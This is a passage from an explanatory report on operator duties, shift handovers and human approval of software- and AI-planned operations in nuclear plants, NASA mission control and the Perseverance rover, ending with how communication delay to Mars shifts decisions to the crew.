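Outside the control room, field operators walk regular rounds. They look for leaks, corrosion, strange noises, missing labels and other problems that a poorly placed sensor would miss. They write readings on sheets that list the expected values, and control room operators review the sheets.

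The US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear facilities of its own that the NRC does not regulate, used to prescribe these sheets in detail. Under its *Conduct of Operations* (2010), managers approved each sheet, including when readings were due and how late they could be. The boxes followed the route of the walk. Operators circled and reported any reading outside its normal range, and if a reading was too late, they wrote down the actual time and the reason. A supervisor reviewed the sheets every shift.

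The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) replaced that order on 5 August. The new seven-page order still requires round sheets, logs, supervisors' reviews and independent checks of critical equipment, but leaves most of the detail to whoever runs the facility. It no longer mentions watching control panels, limiting how many jobs an operator does at once, or repeating instructions back. Existing contracts keep the old requirements until someone amends those contracts. The Department of Energy's *Conduct of Operations* (2025), a separate order for facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy, lists all three practices.

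A well-run site will probably carry on as before, and its managers may be glad to stop documenting how they meet each item. But an inspector who sees an operator act on a mumbled instruction can no longer point to a line in the order, and has to argue instead that the communication was not "accurate, unambiguous".

### How often to look

Checking a value every hour is a convention. Policy writers can set a better interval based on how fast the value can change and how long people need to respond.

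Take the feedwater valve. Suppose that it normally stands 60 percent open, and that if a pump starts to fail, the controller will open it fully in 12 minutes. Starting the standby pump takes 5 minutes. In the worst case the valve begins to move just after the operator has looked at it, so the whole interval passes before anyone can notice. The interval and the response together have to fit inside the 12 minutes:

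interval + 5 < 12, so the interval must be less than 7 minutes.

If the operator checked exactly every 7 minutes, they would find the valve about 83 percent open and would get the standby pump running just as the valve reached its limit.

Even that is too generous, because it assumes that the operator notices even the smallest movement. A valve at 62 percent looks much like one at 60. If the operator notices only changes of 10 points or more, they will miss the first 3 minutes of the drift, and in the worst case the valve reaches 70 percent just after a check. People also miss checks when the phone rings, so two intervals must fit into the time available to allow for one missed check.

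| Assumption | Calculation | Checks must be less than |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices any change | 12 − 5 | 7 minutes apart |
| The operator notices only a change of 10 points | 12 − 5 − 3 | 4 minutes apart |
| The same, and the operator may miss one check | (12 − 5 − 3) ÷ 2 | 2 minutes apart |

Checking every 2 minutes means 240 checks in an eight-hour shift, for one valve. Nobody could do that along with other work, and supervisors required to do it would tick the boxes without making all the checks. The calculation is useful mostly because it shows when a duty is impossible. Here the designer should add an alarm at 70 percent, which would sound after 3 minutes and leave 9 minutes for a response that takes 5.

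By the same sum, hourly checks with a 5-minute response protect only against changes that take more than 65 minutes. The 2010 Department of Energy order normally allowed readings to be up to an hour late, so an operator could read a gauge on time at one o'clock and take the two o'clock reading at three. A policy with that allowance has to assume a two-hour gap between readings, so it protects only against changes that take more than 125 minutes.

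When operators rely on an alarm, somebody must check that the alarm is working. Mandatory standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation help with this by requiring grid operators to ensure that a "real-time assessment" takes place at least every 30 minutes. The assessment uses live data to work out whether the grid is within its limits and would stay there if a line or generator failed. The blackout of 14 August 2003 showed the danger of assuming that no alarm means no problem. Soon after two that afternoon, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without anyone in the control room noticing. Three major lines then sagged into trees and shut off, and the operators made little of phone calls from outsiders who could see that something was wrong. At the regional coordinator, an analyst had stopped the automatic runs of a program that modelled the grid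 and had forgotten to restart them. Shortly after four, the failures spread and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Under a 30-minute rule, an assessment would have been due at least three times between the software failure and the blackout, and each time somebody would have had to find out whether the tools were working. Grid operators must now also have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm software itself has failed.

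### Saying it back and writing it down

Control room operators get much of the information they need by voice, from people at the equipment. The IAEA recommends three-way communication. Suppose an operator asks a colleague in the turbine hall to close valve 12B, pronouncing the letter as "Bravo". The colleague repeats the instruction, and the operator confirms that the repetition is right. The confirmation is also permission to act, so the colleague does not touch the valve before hearing it.

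The method catches mishearing, such as 12D for 12B. It can't catch an operator who names the wrong valve, because the colleague will correctly repeat the wrong number. Under the IAEA guide, people should guard against that error by carrying out an order only when they fully understand the task and by checking that it has had the expected effect.

Written logs preserve details that get lost in speech. The IAEA wants a log for each main position on the shift, written as a narrative that a stranger could follow. It should include changes in the reactor's operating mode, equipment out of service, tests, faults and how the crew dealt with them. If the plant departs from one of its operating limits, the log has to show when the departure began and when the time allowed for it runs out, so that the next shift knows the deadline. Supervisors review the logs of the people under them, and managers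 from outside the shift regularly review the control room's logs.

During an emergency, controlling the plant takes priority over keeping the log, so the log is likely to be least detailed for the minutes that investigators will later care about. That is a good reason to have computers record readings and control actions automatically as well.

### Listening in at mission control

Staff in NASA's mission control rely heavily on hearing other people's conversations to stay aware of what is happening. *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, 1999) describes how this worked during the shuttle programme. The researchers spent more than 130 hours beside flight controllers, during parts of four real missions and 27 simulations, and interviewed them in quiet periods.

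A voice loop is an audio channel that anyone connected to it can hear. Controllers wore headsets and usually followed at least four loops at once:

- the flight director's loop, which everyone monitored;
- the air-to-ground loop, between mission control and the crew;
- a loop to the controller's own support staff in a back room;
- a conference loop, shared with controllers whose systems were connected to theirs, which stayed silent until they needed it.

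One mission used 164 voice loops, and controllers could listen to far more of them than they were allowed to speak on. Only the flight director and the front-room controllers could talk on the flight director's loop, and only the spacecraft communicator could address the astronauts on the air-to-ground loop. Listeners could therefore follow the chain of authority, and anyone who heard a mistake pass along it could speak up through the proper channel. Astronauts read commands back, as field operators do in a plant.

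The flight STS-76, in March 1996, showed the value of listening. During the climb to orbit, a specialist in a back room saw the amount of hydraulic fluid in one system falling. He and the front-room controller for mechanical systems estimated the leak separately, compared answers, and settled on 0.3 to 0.6 percent a minute, below the 1 percent cut-off for abandoning the climb. The front-room controller then briefly reported a leak to the flight director, without explaining how they had reached that conclusion.

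Many other controllers began listening to the mechanical team's back-room loop as soon as they heard this. When the team recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, the flight director had to ask every controller how a shorter flight would affect their system. Those who had listened in had already started working out the answer. The mission ultimately lasted nine days.

Patterson and colleagues also noticed that controllers listened to a colleague's loop before calling, to judge whether the colleague was too busy to talk. The flight director could also follow a team's diagnosis by listening, without asking for an update. Some controllers not working on STS-76 chose to follow the launch on the loops in an empty room because they learned more that way than from the observation deck.

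The study set out to explain why the loops succeeded and had no control room without loops for comparison, so it can show what controllers used them for but not how many errors they prevented. The researchers counted it as an advantage that controllers pass each other conclusions ("there is a hydraulic leak") rather than raw pressures. This saves time when the conclusion is right, but it can also spread a wrong one. At Three Mile Island, a loop would have passed on the mistaken belief that the relief valve was shut just as efficiently.

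### Handing over

The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Shift Routines and Operating Practices* (1993) defines a shift change, or turnover, as the formal transfer of duties and responsibilities from one person to another. The IAEA calls for a written procedure for it. The two crews walk along the panels and read the checklists and logs together. Other work in the control room stops, and phone calls and visitors are kept to a minimum. The crews should not change over while the reactor is starting up or the plant is unstable. Nobody from the old shift may leave until their replacement has clearly declared that they accept the duty, and the replacement should not accept until both are convinced that the information has been understood.

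Less is known about what people actually do at handovers. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, compared four workplaces, including shuttle mission control and two Canadian nuclear plants. They listed 21 ways to make a handover safer, then checked notes from earlier fieldwork to see which ones people used. The notes covered 16 handovers in mission control and the work of 27 people at the nuclear plants. The researchers had interviewed all 27 about handovers and watched most of them at one.

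| | Shuttle mission control | Canadian nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | About 10 minutes | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Written summary beforehand | A paragraph in the log | Not observed |
| How the new person checks the current state | Looks at displays and listens to the loops | "Walks the board", reviewing the panels and alarms |
| Views on plans and backup plans | Passed on routinely | Not observed |
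| Sign that responsibility has moved | The new person starts answering the loops | The new person takes the seat |
| Hearing other people's handovers | Always, over the loops | Not observed |
| Old shift stays to watch | An hour's overlap | Rare |

Ohio State University's *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control* (1998), an earlier account of the shuttle research, puts the conversation at only about five minutes. Either figure is a small part of the hour. Incoming controllers read the logs first and then asked open questions, such as what was going on with a particular system. The answers covered things that logs tend to leave out, such as events nobody could yet explain.

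The hour of overlap let the outgoing controller hear the incoming controller at work and correct a misunderstanding before it did harm. But at a plant with three shifts a day, an hour's overlap adds 3 × 365 = 1,095 staff hours a year for each post. For a crew of four, that is 4,380 hours, the work of about two and a half people at 1,700 hours each.

A less demanding practice from mission control may suit the new reactors. On-call controllers received a 15-minute update every day, so they knew the recent situation if a colleague phoned. Part 53 lets a plant's engineering expert be off site, and a company could require the same daily update for that expert. An engineer who answers the phone within a minute would then already know, for example, about a pump fault from the day before.

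Researchers never saw anyone read information back during a handover in any of the four workplaces. This may not be a lapse, because reading back suits a one-line order much better than a ten-minute account of a plant. Questions served part of the same purpose. Incoming mission controllers asked 75 questions in the 16 handovers, and 8 were attempts to catch errors, such as asking whether the colleague knew something for sure. A newcomer has not spent eight hours getting used to an explanation, which may be what helped at Three Mile Island, if the operator who credited the arriving supervisor was right.

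Patterson and colleagues recorded which handover practices people used, but did not measure whether handovers with more of them went better. They also relied on notes that observers had taken for other purposes, so a practice missing from the table may have been used but not written down. It is reasonable for a policy to copy these practices, most of which take little effort, but not to treat any of them as proven.

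### Duties that leave evidence

One objection to stating these duties is that people can't be ordered to pay attention. Experiments have found that people lose track of processes that automation handles for them, and a written instruction is unlikely to change that.

The objection is right about attention, and it is a good argument against writing duties as states of mind. It is weaker against duties that produce something another person can examine. The duties in this section vary widely in how much they produce that can be examined.

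| Duty | Evidence it leaves | How people fake it, or do it without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Stay alert at the controls | Only that the person was there | Sitting in the right place |
| Read a gauge every hour | A number and a time | Copying the last number |
| Walk a round | A completed sheet | Signing without going |
| Read back an order | The other person hears it | Repeating the words without picturing the valve |
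| Keep a log | A narrative that others can compare with the plant's computer records | Writing "no change" |
| Hand over | A summary, and the questions that the new person asks | Reading the checklist aloud |

In 1992 the NRC warned plants that some staff had signed for rounds they had not made. Investigators could establish this by comparing the signed sheets with electronic door records. A handwritten gauge reading allows a similar check when a computer also records the gauge, because a mismatch can show that nobody looked at it.

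Small changes to the wording of a duty make it harder to do without thinking. Operators can be asked to record how far a valve has moved since the last reading and why, instead of its position. They can't do this by copying, and have to work out what the value means as well as notice it. At a handover, the new person could describe the state of the plant and its most likely problem in their own words before accepting the duty. This would show the old shift whether the newcomer had understood, which a signature does not, but nobody in the 2004 study did it, so it would need a trial.

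Every such duty also takes time away from watching, and if a policy lists forty of them, supervisors will treat them as formalities. A company can use the checking interval calculation to decide which checks to keep. It can keep those that are frequent enough to catch a change before it does harm, and hand the rest to alarms or drop them.

The duty to stay alert is probably the first one to drop. Under the 2010 Department of Energy order, operators were expected to be "alert and attentive" to their panels. Most people would agree with that aim, but operators can't show on an ordinary night that they complied, and after an accident nearly all of them will seem not to have. The rule does little to help a crew notice a stuck valve and makes it very easy to blame them for missing it.

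## Approving plans that software has written

A signature on a plan doesn't prove that the approver understood it, especially if software wrote the plan and the approver didn't have to think through each step. NASA's Mars rover missions are an example of how organisations deal with this. Software has helped plan the rovers' days since 2004, and in December 2025 an AI model chose the route for two drives.

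### A planning day

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs Perseverance, a car-sized rover that landed in Jezero Crater in February 2021. Its planners work across North America and Europe, according to *COCPIT Mars Perseverance Rover*, an account of their main planning tool. They count time in Martian days, or sols, each about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth.

Verma, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*, describe three groups on duty every planning day. The downlink group evaluates the sol that has just ended. The tactical uplink group writes and checks the commands for the next one, and a campaign group prepares plans for the few sols after that. A single plan passes through these steps:

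| Step | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Downlink and assessment | Staff read the rover's data and judge its health and what it achieved | Downlink staff for each system |
| Goals | A kickoff meeting reviews the last sol and agrees what to do next | Science lead |
| Activity plan | Planners fit the activities to the time, power and data available | Uplink lead, with the science lead |
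| Command sequences | Rover planners write the drive and arm commands; other teams write theirs | Each team, for its own commands |
| Integration | An engineer combines the sequences and runs them in a simulator | Sequence integration engineer |
| Review | Teams report their checks and any rule they want to waive | Uplink lead |
| Uplink | NASA's deep-space antennas send the commands | Uplink lead, who gives the final approval |

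The uplink lead's role resembles a flight director's on a crewed flight. On the 2004 rovers, a mission manager gave the final approval. On earlier rovers, the scientist who chaired the goals meeting settled disagreements, then followed the plan through the rest of the shift to make sure late changes did not defeat its purpose. According to NASA, Perseverance also has a "tactical documentarian" who records each decision and the reason for it, so that the next day's team knows why the plan changed.

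The operators who collect rock samples rotate so that each can follow an activity from start to finish. One operator plans the activity on the first day, writes its commands on the second and studies the results on the third. They then join that day's uplink shift, ready to help re-plan if the activity failed. Operators therefore find out quickly when they approved something that did not work. Rover planners get less of this feedback, because a separate team studies the results of drives.

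The planning day for Mars rovers has become much shorter. The 2004 rovers and Curiosity, which landed in 2012, each began with two teams covering 16 hours. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perseverance's designers aimed for five hours, and that a one-sol plan now takes under six hours on average.

Approvers have little time to check a plan. When the rover landed, the mission had about 800 flight rules, which are restrictions on how to use the machine, such as a limit on a motor. Software checked about 60 of them, and people had to check the other 740. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than six hours. Many rules don't apply on a given day, and the teams divided the work, but no single approver could have checked everything.

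### Approving the tool instead of the commands

Rover planners were approving commands written by software long before AI models could plan a drive. A day's drive or sampling activity can take hundreds or thousands of lines of commands. A planner sketches the drive on a three-dimensional view of the terrain, and small programs called macros turn the sketch into commands.

Experienced staff review each macro before anyone uses it. When someone proposes changing a macro, tests run on the whole library and show which outputs would change. The daily reviewer can then concentrate on whether the drive suits the ground. As with a power plant's load-following limits, people make part of the judgement well in advance.

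JPL approved the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, in a similar way. Verma and colleagues describe nine first-time activities on Mars, each with extra safety limits. Engineers first ran a function in a way that made failure harmless. For example, they had the rover estimate its position from camera images but did not use the result. They also lowered the height at which the rover would treat a rock as a hazard, so it would stop for harmless ones. In the last test, they commanded the rover to a point behind a large rock and tightened the suspension limits, so the rover would stop if a front wheel began to climb.

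People still chose the destination and drew "keep-out zones" around hazards that AutoNav could not detect. By December 2025 the rover had done more than 90 percent of its driving autonomously, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

### MAPGEN

MAPGEN, which NASA used for Spirit and Opportunity from 2004, was the first planning software to propose a whole day's activities for a Mars rover. It combined a JPL planning tool with an automated planner from NASA's Ames Research Center. John Bresina and colleagues at Ames described the division of work between the software and people.

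Scientists usually asked for more than the rover could do in a sol. Staff entered the requests with their priorities and the relations between them, such as "take this picture before the arm moves". The software proposed a plan that fitted in as many requests as it could. The tactical activity planner, a member of the uplink team, then adjusted it. If the planner moved a drive to an hour later, the software moved the activities tied to it and kept incompatible ones apart. The software enforced the constraints, and people decided which of the many permitted plans was best.

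Bresina and colleagues found that operators tended to add activities a few at a time, because a complete plan generated all at once was hard to understand. Operators also wanted to know why an activity could not fit into the plan, but the software was poor at showing this. For example, an operator who can't see that two activities need the same camera won't know whether to drop one or ask a scientist to relax a constraint.

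The job also depended on knowledge that was not in the software. In *My first day roving on Mars*, a new activity planner on Opportunity describes sitting in on the goals meeting, working through the plan with specialists in heat, power and mobility, and learning by watching colleagues work.

### A software agent in mission control

Software took over a more routine job at mission control in Houston. Officers at one position exchanged files with the International Space Station and copied them between computer systems on the ground so that other staff could use them. Maarten Sierhuis, William Clancey and colleagues studied the officers' work and simulated it with software "agents" representing the people and their tools. They turned part of the simulation into a working system, OCAMS, which entered service in 2008.

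Sierhuis and colleagues reported that flight controllers relied on the software around the clock during its first six months. It took over the repetitive copying, and the officers remained responsible for getting the files to the right people.

The case for approval in advance is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo. A rover that drives into deep sand may never come out, as happened to Spirit in 2009. Nobody needs to approve each copy beforehand, because an officer can usually resend one that fails.

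### Approving a plan that the rover will change

Until October 2023, Perseverance's team sent the rover a timetable with a set start time for each activity. The team allowed extra time because it could not know exactly how long a drive or a motor's warm-up would take, so the rover often sat awake and idle, using power.

Software on the Perseverance rover now schedules its activities, according to *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). The team sends a list of activities and the limits on each, such as when it may start, what must come first and whether it is optional. The onboard planner uses these to build a schedule. It revises the schedule every hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or takes more or less time than expected.

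Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counted 384 plans covering 656 sols up to 25 September 2025, and 10,688 rounds of scheduling, or about 28 for each plan that people approved. No person saw those schedules before the rover acted on them, so the approver was in effect approving the limits on scheduling.

Limits are harder to check than a timetable. Suppose (with invented times) that the rover starts taking pictures at noon, which should take 40 minutes, then needs 10 minutes to put the camera away before driving. The drive must begin by 13:30. Planners using the old method might have scheduled the drive for 13:00, but the new method lets it start as soon as the rover is ready, at 12:50. If the pictures take much longer than expected, the rover could miss that 13:30 deadline, so the plan needs to stop the pictures at 13:20.

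An approver who looks only at the expected schedule will see a drive at 12:50 whether or not the plan includes the cut-off. The team mainly simulates the expected case. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that engineers first considered simulating every way a sol could unfold, then decided to simulate the most likely one, send the plan and react to real problems. Limits on the rover's activities rule out many of the alternatives, and its fault protection can stop it if something goes wrong. This approach is reasonable when a mistake usually means losing a sol, but it would be a poor choice for a plan that could, in rare cases, lose the rover.

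Before JPL began using the planner regularly, the team tried its basic functions on Mars three times between May and July 2023, and more than 150 staff completed the training. The team also listed in advance the problems that would make it go back to timetables, including repeated shifts of more than eight hours, weaknesses in the checking of commands, and almost any odd behaviour in the software that controls heating. This let staff stop relying on the planner without first having to argue that the problems were bad enough.

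They have not needed it for routine planning. Chien reports very few faults, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain of more than 10 percent in scientific productivity. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes a cold sol on which the arm's joints took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than any model predicted. A timetable would have commanded the arm too early and caused a fault. The onboard planner waited, which saved both the arm activity and a later drive.

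Approvers can also be too cautious. In its first year, the planner saved about 10 percent of the power from the rover's generator, but the rover wasted roughly half of that, largely because the models on Earth underestimated how much energy it would have. Only one of 45 three-sol weekend plans ended with the battery below 80 percent. The team partly compensates for this by marking some activities as optional and leaving them out of the power calculation. Over a stretch of more than 300 sols, 96 percent of the optional activities ran successfully, according to Chien.

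### The drives that Claude planned

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes that generative AI had planned, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). These were the first AI-planned drives on another world. JPL used Anthropic's Claude AI models to plan them.

A rover planner normally marks a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. For these drives, Claude analysed data on the slope of the ground and images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a spacecraft orbiting Mars. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

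Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's markup language.

JPL then ran the commands through its "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's predicted positions and looked for hazards along the way. However, all of these variables can look right even if the map is wrong about the sand.

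The rover planners also reviewed the route and made minor changes. They divided one part more finely, where it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides, because pictures from the ground showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit. JPL says the AI used the same imagery and data that human planners rely on, but Anthropic notes that Claude had not seen these ground-level pictures, so the known correction came from information the software lacked.

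AutoNav further protected the drives, since the rover could still steer around obstacles between waypoints, but this makes the result harder to interpret. The combination of AI model, simulator, human editors and onboard hazard avoidance worked twice, but the drives don't show how often the model would have chosen a bad route, or whether its routes were better than a human planner's on the same ground.

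The distances were not unusual either, as Perseverance had driven 411.7 metres in one sol that June. The main benefit would be less labour. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate Claude would halve route-planning time. This is plausible, but the estimate is based on two drives and reported by the company that sells the model.

The tool was still on trial in August 2026, when Loupia reported in *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* that NASA was testing AI for preparing routes, alongside the established use of AutoNav. In October, Vandi Verma, JPL's chief engineer for robotic operations, published *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*.

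JPL has a strong reason to save staff time. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, 53.2 percent of the robotic operations team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that because of budget cuts the team could replace only 40 percent of them. Rovers have also lost time on Mars because people were kept closely involved. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) cites a study of three Curiosity campaigns in which 48 percent of sols contributed little to the mission's goals.

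### An assistant for power plants

The nuclear industry has started with a much more limited use. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, made its assistant available across the North American fleet (*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA)*, 2026). It answers questions in plain language, cites the source records, and searches reports of past events at other plants. Its troubleshooting function was still in development.

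None of these functions operates plant equipment. Staff use the assistant to find a document, and a licensed operator still decides what to do and works the controls. A wrong answer can therefore affect the reactor only if a person acts on it, whereas a rover carries out an approved file with no one in between.

The assistant can still influence what people do. Suppose a technician asks how long a pump may run without cooling water, and the answer cites the manual for a different model. The citation helps only if the technician opens it and notices the mismatch. Using the assistant for troubleshooting will bring it closer to writing plans, because a list of suggested checks is a kind of plan. Before then, plants should decide who must read the cited page and for which questions.

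### What two layers of review are worth

Organisations usually defend software-written plans by pointing to the number of checks. Suppose 2 percent of plans are bad, a reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad ones, and a simulator catches 90 percent. (All three rates are invented.) The reviewer misses one bad plan in five and the simulator misses one in ten:

0.02 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent.

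Out of 10,000 plans, 200 are bad, 40 get past the reviewer and 4 get past both.

The calculation assumes that the simulator is as likely to catch the 40 bad plans the reviewer missed as the other 160. If the same features make a plan's faults hard for both to catch, the simulator will catch a smaller share of the 40. In every row below, the simulator catches 90 percent of the 200 bad plans and misses 20, and only the number that both miss changes.

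| Overlap between the misses | Simulator catches, of the 40 the reviewer missed | Bad plans sent, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None: the simulator catches everything the reviewer missed | 40 | 0 |
| Independent | 36 | 4 |
| Partial | 28 | 12 |
| Complete: the reviewer also missed everything the simulator missed | 20 | 20 |

In the last row, 0.2 percent of plans are bad when they go out, five times the 0.04 percent for independent checks. The reviewer adds nothing in this case, since the simulator alone would have let through the same 20 bad plans. Perseverance's team approved 384 plans in just under two years, or about 195 a year. At that pace, 0.04 percent is about one bad plan every 13 years, and 0.2 percent is about one every two and a half years.

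There are several reasons to expect some overlap on a rover mission.

**Checks may rely on the same data as the plan.** As Perseverance climbed out of its crater, it reached a slope that planners had judged easy because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was loose, and drive after drive stopped because the wheels slipped. If a simulator's soil settings come from the same judgement, it will also predict an easy drive, and so may an AI model that looks at the same pictures.

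**Software that checks a plan may use the same method as the software that wrote it.** Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the tool planners use on Earth to predict Perseverance's schedule runs the same algorithms as the planner on the rover. That makes it good at predicting what the rover will do. But if an algorithm contains a mistake, the prediction will contain it too, so comparing the prediction with the rover's schedule won't reveal it. An AI model that checks its own route has the same weakness.

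Reviewers may check a plan less closely when they know a simulator will run next, and even less closely when they have already seen the plan pass a simulation.

Better software may not reduce the share of bad plans that get past review, because the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an improvement in the software cuts the share of bad plans it writes from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The reviewer now sees a bad plan once in 200 instead of once in 50, and the remaining mistakes are probably subtler. If the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80 percent to 20 percent, then 0.4 percent of plans are bad after review (0.005 × 0.80), the same as before (0.02 × 0.20).

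An organisation can reduce the overlap by deliberately making its checks different. With the ripples in the corridor, for example, the planners had pictures from a different camera. A reviewer could also mark the hazards on a map before seeing the software's route, which would show where the two disagree. This takes longer than reading a finished route, so reviewers might do it for one drive in five, or only for drives on unfamiliar ground.

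### What an approver needs

Someone who has to judge a plan without having written it needs more than the plan. For a rover's route, the uplink lead or rover planner should have:

- the goal of the drive and the limits it has to respect;
- the data the software used, how old it is, and what relevant data it did not see;
- the routes it rejected, and why;
- what each automatic check covered, and what it did not;
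- the worst case that the limits permit, as well as the expected one;
- the software's known habits;
- enough time to read all this, and a smaller plan that is ready to send instead.

JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how its Caspian program draws the paths that the Perseverance rover considered as it drove, so that planners can see why it picked one over the others. That display uses data from a finished drive, but a reviewer needs something similar for a route that the rover has not driven yet.

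It helps operators to know the software's habits, because even predictable software can surprise them. The rover's onboard planner normally starts an activity as early as allowed, even when waiting would save power. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend showing operators such biases so that they can work with them. The team had not fully managed this, since it was still using three power models that disagreed, and the people planning the rover's day could not see some of its heating behaviour.

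The smaller plan is meant to make it easier to refuse a doubtful drive. If the only alternative is to waste a sol, the approver is under pressure to accept. With a short, safe drive also available, refusing means the rover travels perhaps 100 metres less.

Approval can also be partial. Before JPL sent Perseverance new flight software in August 2025, it polled the approvers, as it does for every full release. Engineers had taken motors from the test rover on Earth for other work, and the driving tests were not finished. The project sent the software but kept the untested driving features switched off until their tests were complete.

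Approvers also need to know how to do the job the software has taken over. Rover planners take longer to train than anyone else on the robotic operations team, up to about a year at half time, and they learn by doing more and more of the real work under supervision. Anthropic lists reduced training time among the benefits of AI planning, but it is a benefit only if the people who review the routes have learned to plan them some other way. Having trainees plan some drives by hand and compare their routes with the software's would preserve the skill, though it would take up some of the time saved.

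### When approval becomes routine

Several patterns in the records suggest that approvers have stopped judging plans:

- They take the same few minutes over a difficult plan as over a simple one.
- Months pass without a refusal, an edit or a question.
- The same waiver comes up every week, and nobody changes the rule or the plan.
- Staff find problems after uplink that were visible in the review material.
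- Approvers can't say what would have made them refuse the last plan.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A year without edits might mean that the software has become very good. Approving a plan that goes against the guidelines is not necessarily careless either. In March 2025 the operators noticed that a rock was rougher than their guidelines for placing the drill allowed. The scientists badly wanted it, so the team accepted the risk, and the drill slipped and failed to clear a patch. In another case, the team debated whether a small rock might damage the rover, concluded that it could only interrupt the work, and went ahead. The rock moved, but the drill got deep enough to be useful. In both cases the reviewers did their job by noticing the problem and weighing its consequences before they approved the plan.

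Planting mistakes in plans is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers approve them because the software is good or because they aren't paying attention. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners watch. A rover team could add a flawed route to a practice plan, or to a real one at an early stage, if a named person removes it before the final simulation. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of bad plans should find about 16 of 20 planted mistakes, and finding only 10 would suggest a problem. At one planted mistake a month, this test would take 20 months, so the whole team would need to pool its results.

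## Assigning roles when the supervisors are far away

A rover can sit still overnight while people on Earth decide on its next drive, but the crew of a leaking spacecraft can't wait. A role policy for a crewed flight to Mars therefore can't leave every decision to mission control. Someone operating a reactor from another state gets its signals in a fraction of a second, but can't do anything by hand at the plant and relies on a connection that can fail.

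### What a 20-minute signal rules out

When Mars is near its farthest point, about 401 million kilometres away, a radio signal travelling at 300,000 kilometres per second takes about 22 minutes to get there. If we round that to 20 minutes, readings from a fault at noon reach Earth at 12:20, and an answer sent immediately arrives at 12:40. The crew or the software on board must therefore handle any fault that needs a response in less than 40 minutes.

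Forty minutes is the minimum, because it leaves the controllers no time to think. Suppose a cooling loop is leaking and will be empty in 30 minutes. Controllers need 10 minutes to find the leak, and the crew needs 5 to close the right valves. (These numbers are invented.) The delay counts twice, once for the readings and once for the answer:

2 × delay + 10 + 5 = minutes required

If the controllers first have to ask the crew something, such as whether a pipe feels cold, the question and its answer add two more crossings.

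| One-way delay | Minutes required if Earth asks nothing | Minutes required if Earth asks one question |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 seconds (the Moon) | 15 | 15 |
| 50 seconds (a nearby asteroid) | 17 | 18 |
| 5 minutes | 25 | 35 |
| 20 minutes | 55 | 95 |

With a one-way delay of five minutes, Earth can handle the leak only if nobody needs to ask a question. A crew flying to Mars passes through all of these delays, so who should handle the leak changes during the flight. With one question allowed, the total time reaches 30 minutes at a one-way delay of 3.75 minutes, when the crew is about 67 million kilometres from Earth. A flight rule could assign the leak to the crew from that point, and assign slower faults to them later or never.

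Some rights, such as a veto, can stop working when signals take 20 minutes to travel each way. Suppose onboard software announces an action and carries it out unless Earth objects within 30 minutes. Earth's objection would arrive 40 minutes after the announcement at the earliest, so Earth has no veto. The three-way communication that power plants use also becomes very slow. The crew receives the order after 20 minutes, Earth hears the crew repeat it after 40, and the crew receives the confirmation that permits them to act after an hour.

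The delay also reduces controllers' situation awareness. They see the spacecraft as it was 20 minutes ago, and a command they send now will arrive 20 minutes from now. They therefore have to predict the spacecraft's condition 40 minutes after their latest reading. They can do this for slow trends, such as a filter clogging over a week, so controllers on Earth can keep the duties of analysing trends and planning ahead.

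### Why crews depend on Earth

*Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, explains that NASA has run its crewed flights mainly from the ground because the communication delay was practically nonexistent. A large team on Earth let NASA fly smaller crews in simpler, lighter spacecraft at lower cost. Moving work to the crew gives up some of those savings, because a crew of four then needs knowledge that used to be spread across a control room and its support staff.

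In July 2021, thrusters on Nauka, a Russian module that had just docked with the International Space Station, fired by mistake and turned the station out of position. Over a fast link, ground controllers fired thrusters elsewhere on the station and regained control in under an hour. Near Mars, their first command would have arrived at least 40 minutes after the trouble began. A single incident can't show how often crews need this kind of help, but a planner should review past station faults in the same way, identifying when in each one the crew would have had to act alone.

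### NASA's experiment with delayed crews

In May and June 2012, Frank and colleagues ran an experiment to study how NASA should divide work between the ground and the spacecraft when signals take a long time to travel between them. They used the Deep Space Habitat, a mock-up of living and working quarters at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Each crew had a commander and three flight engineers, supported by a team at eight consoles in the mission control building. All were experienced astronauts and flight controllers.

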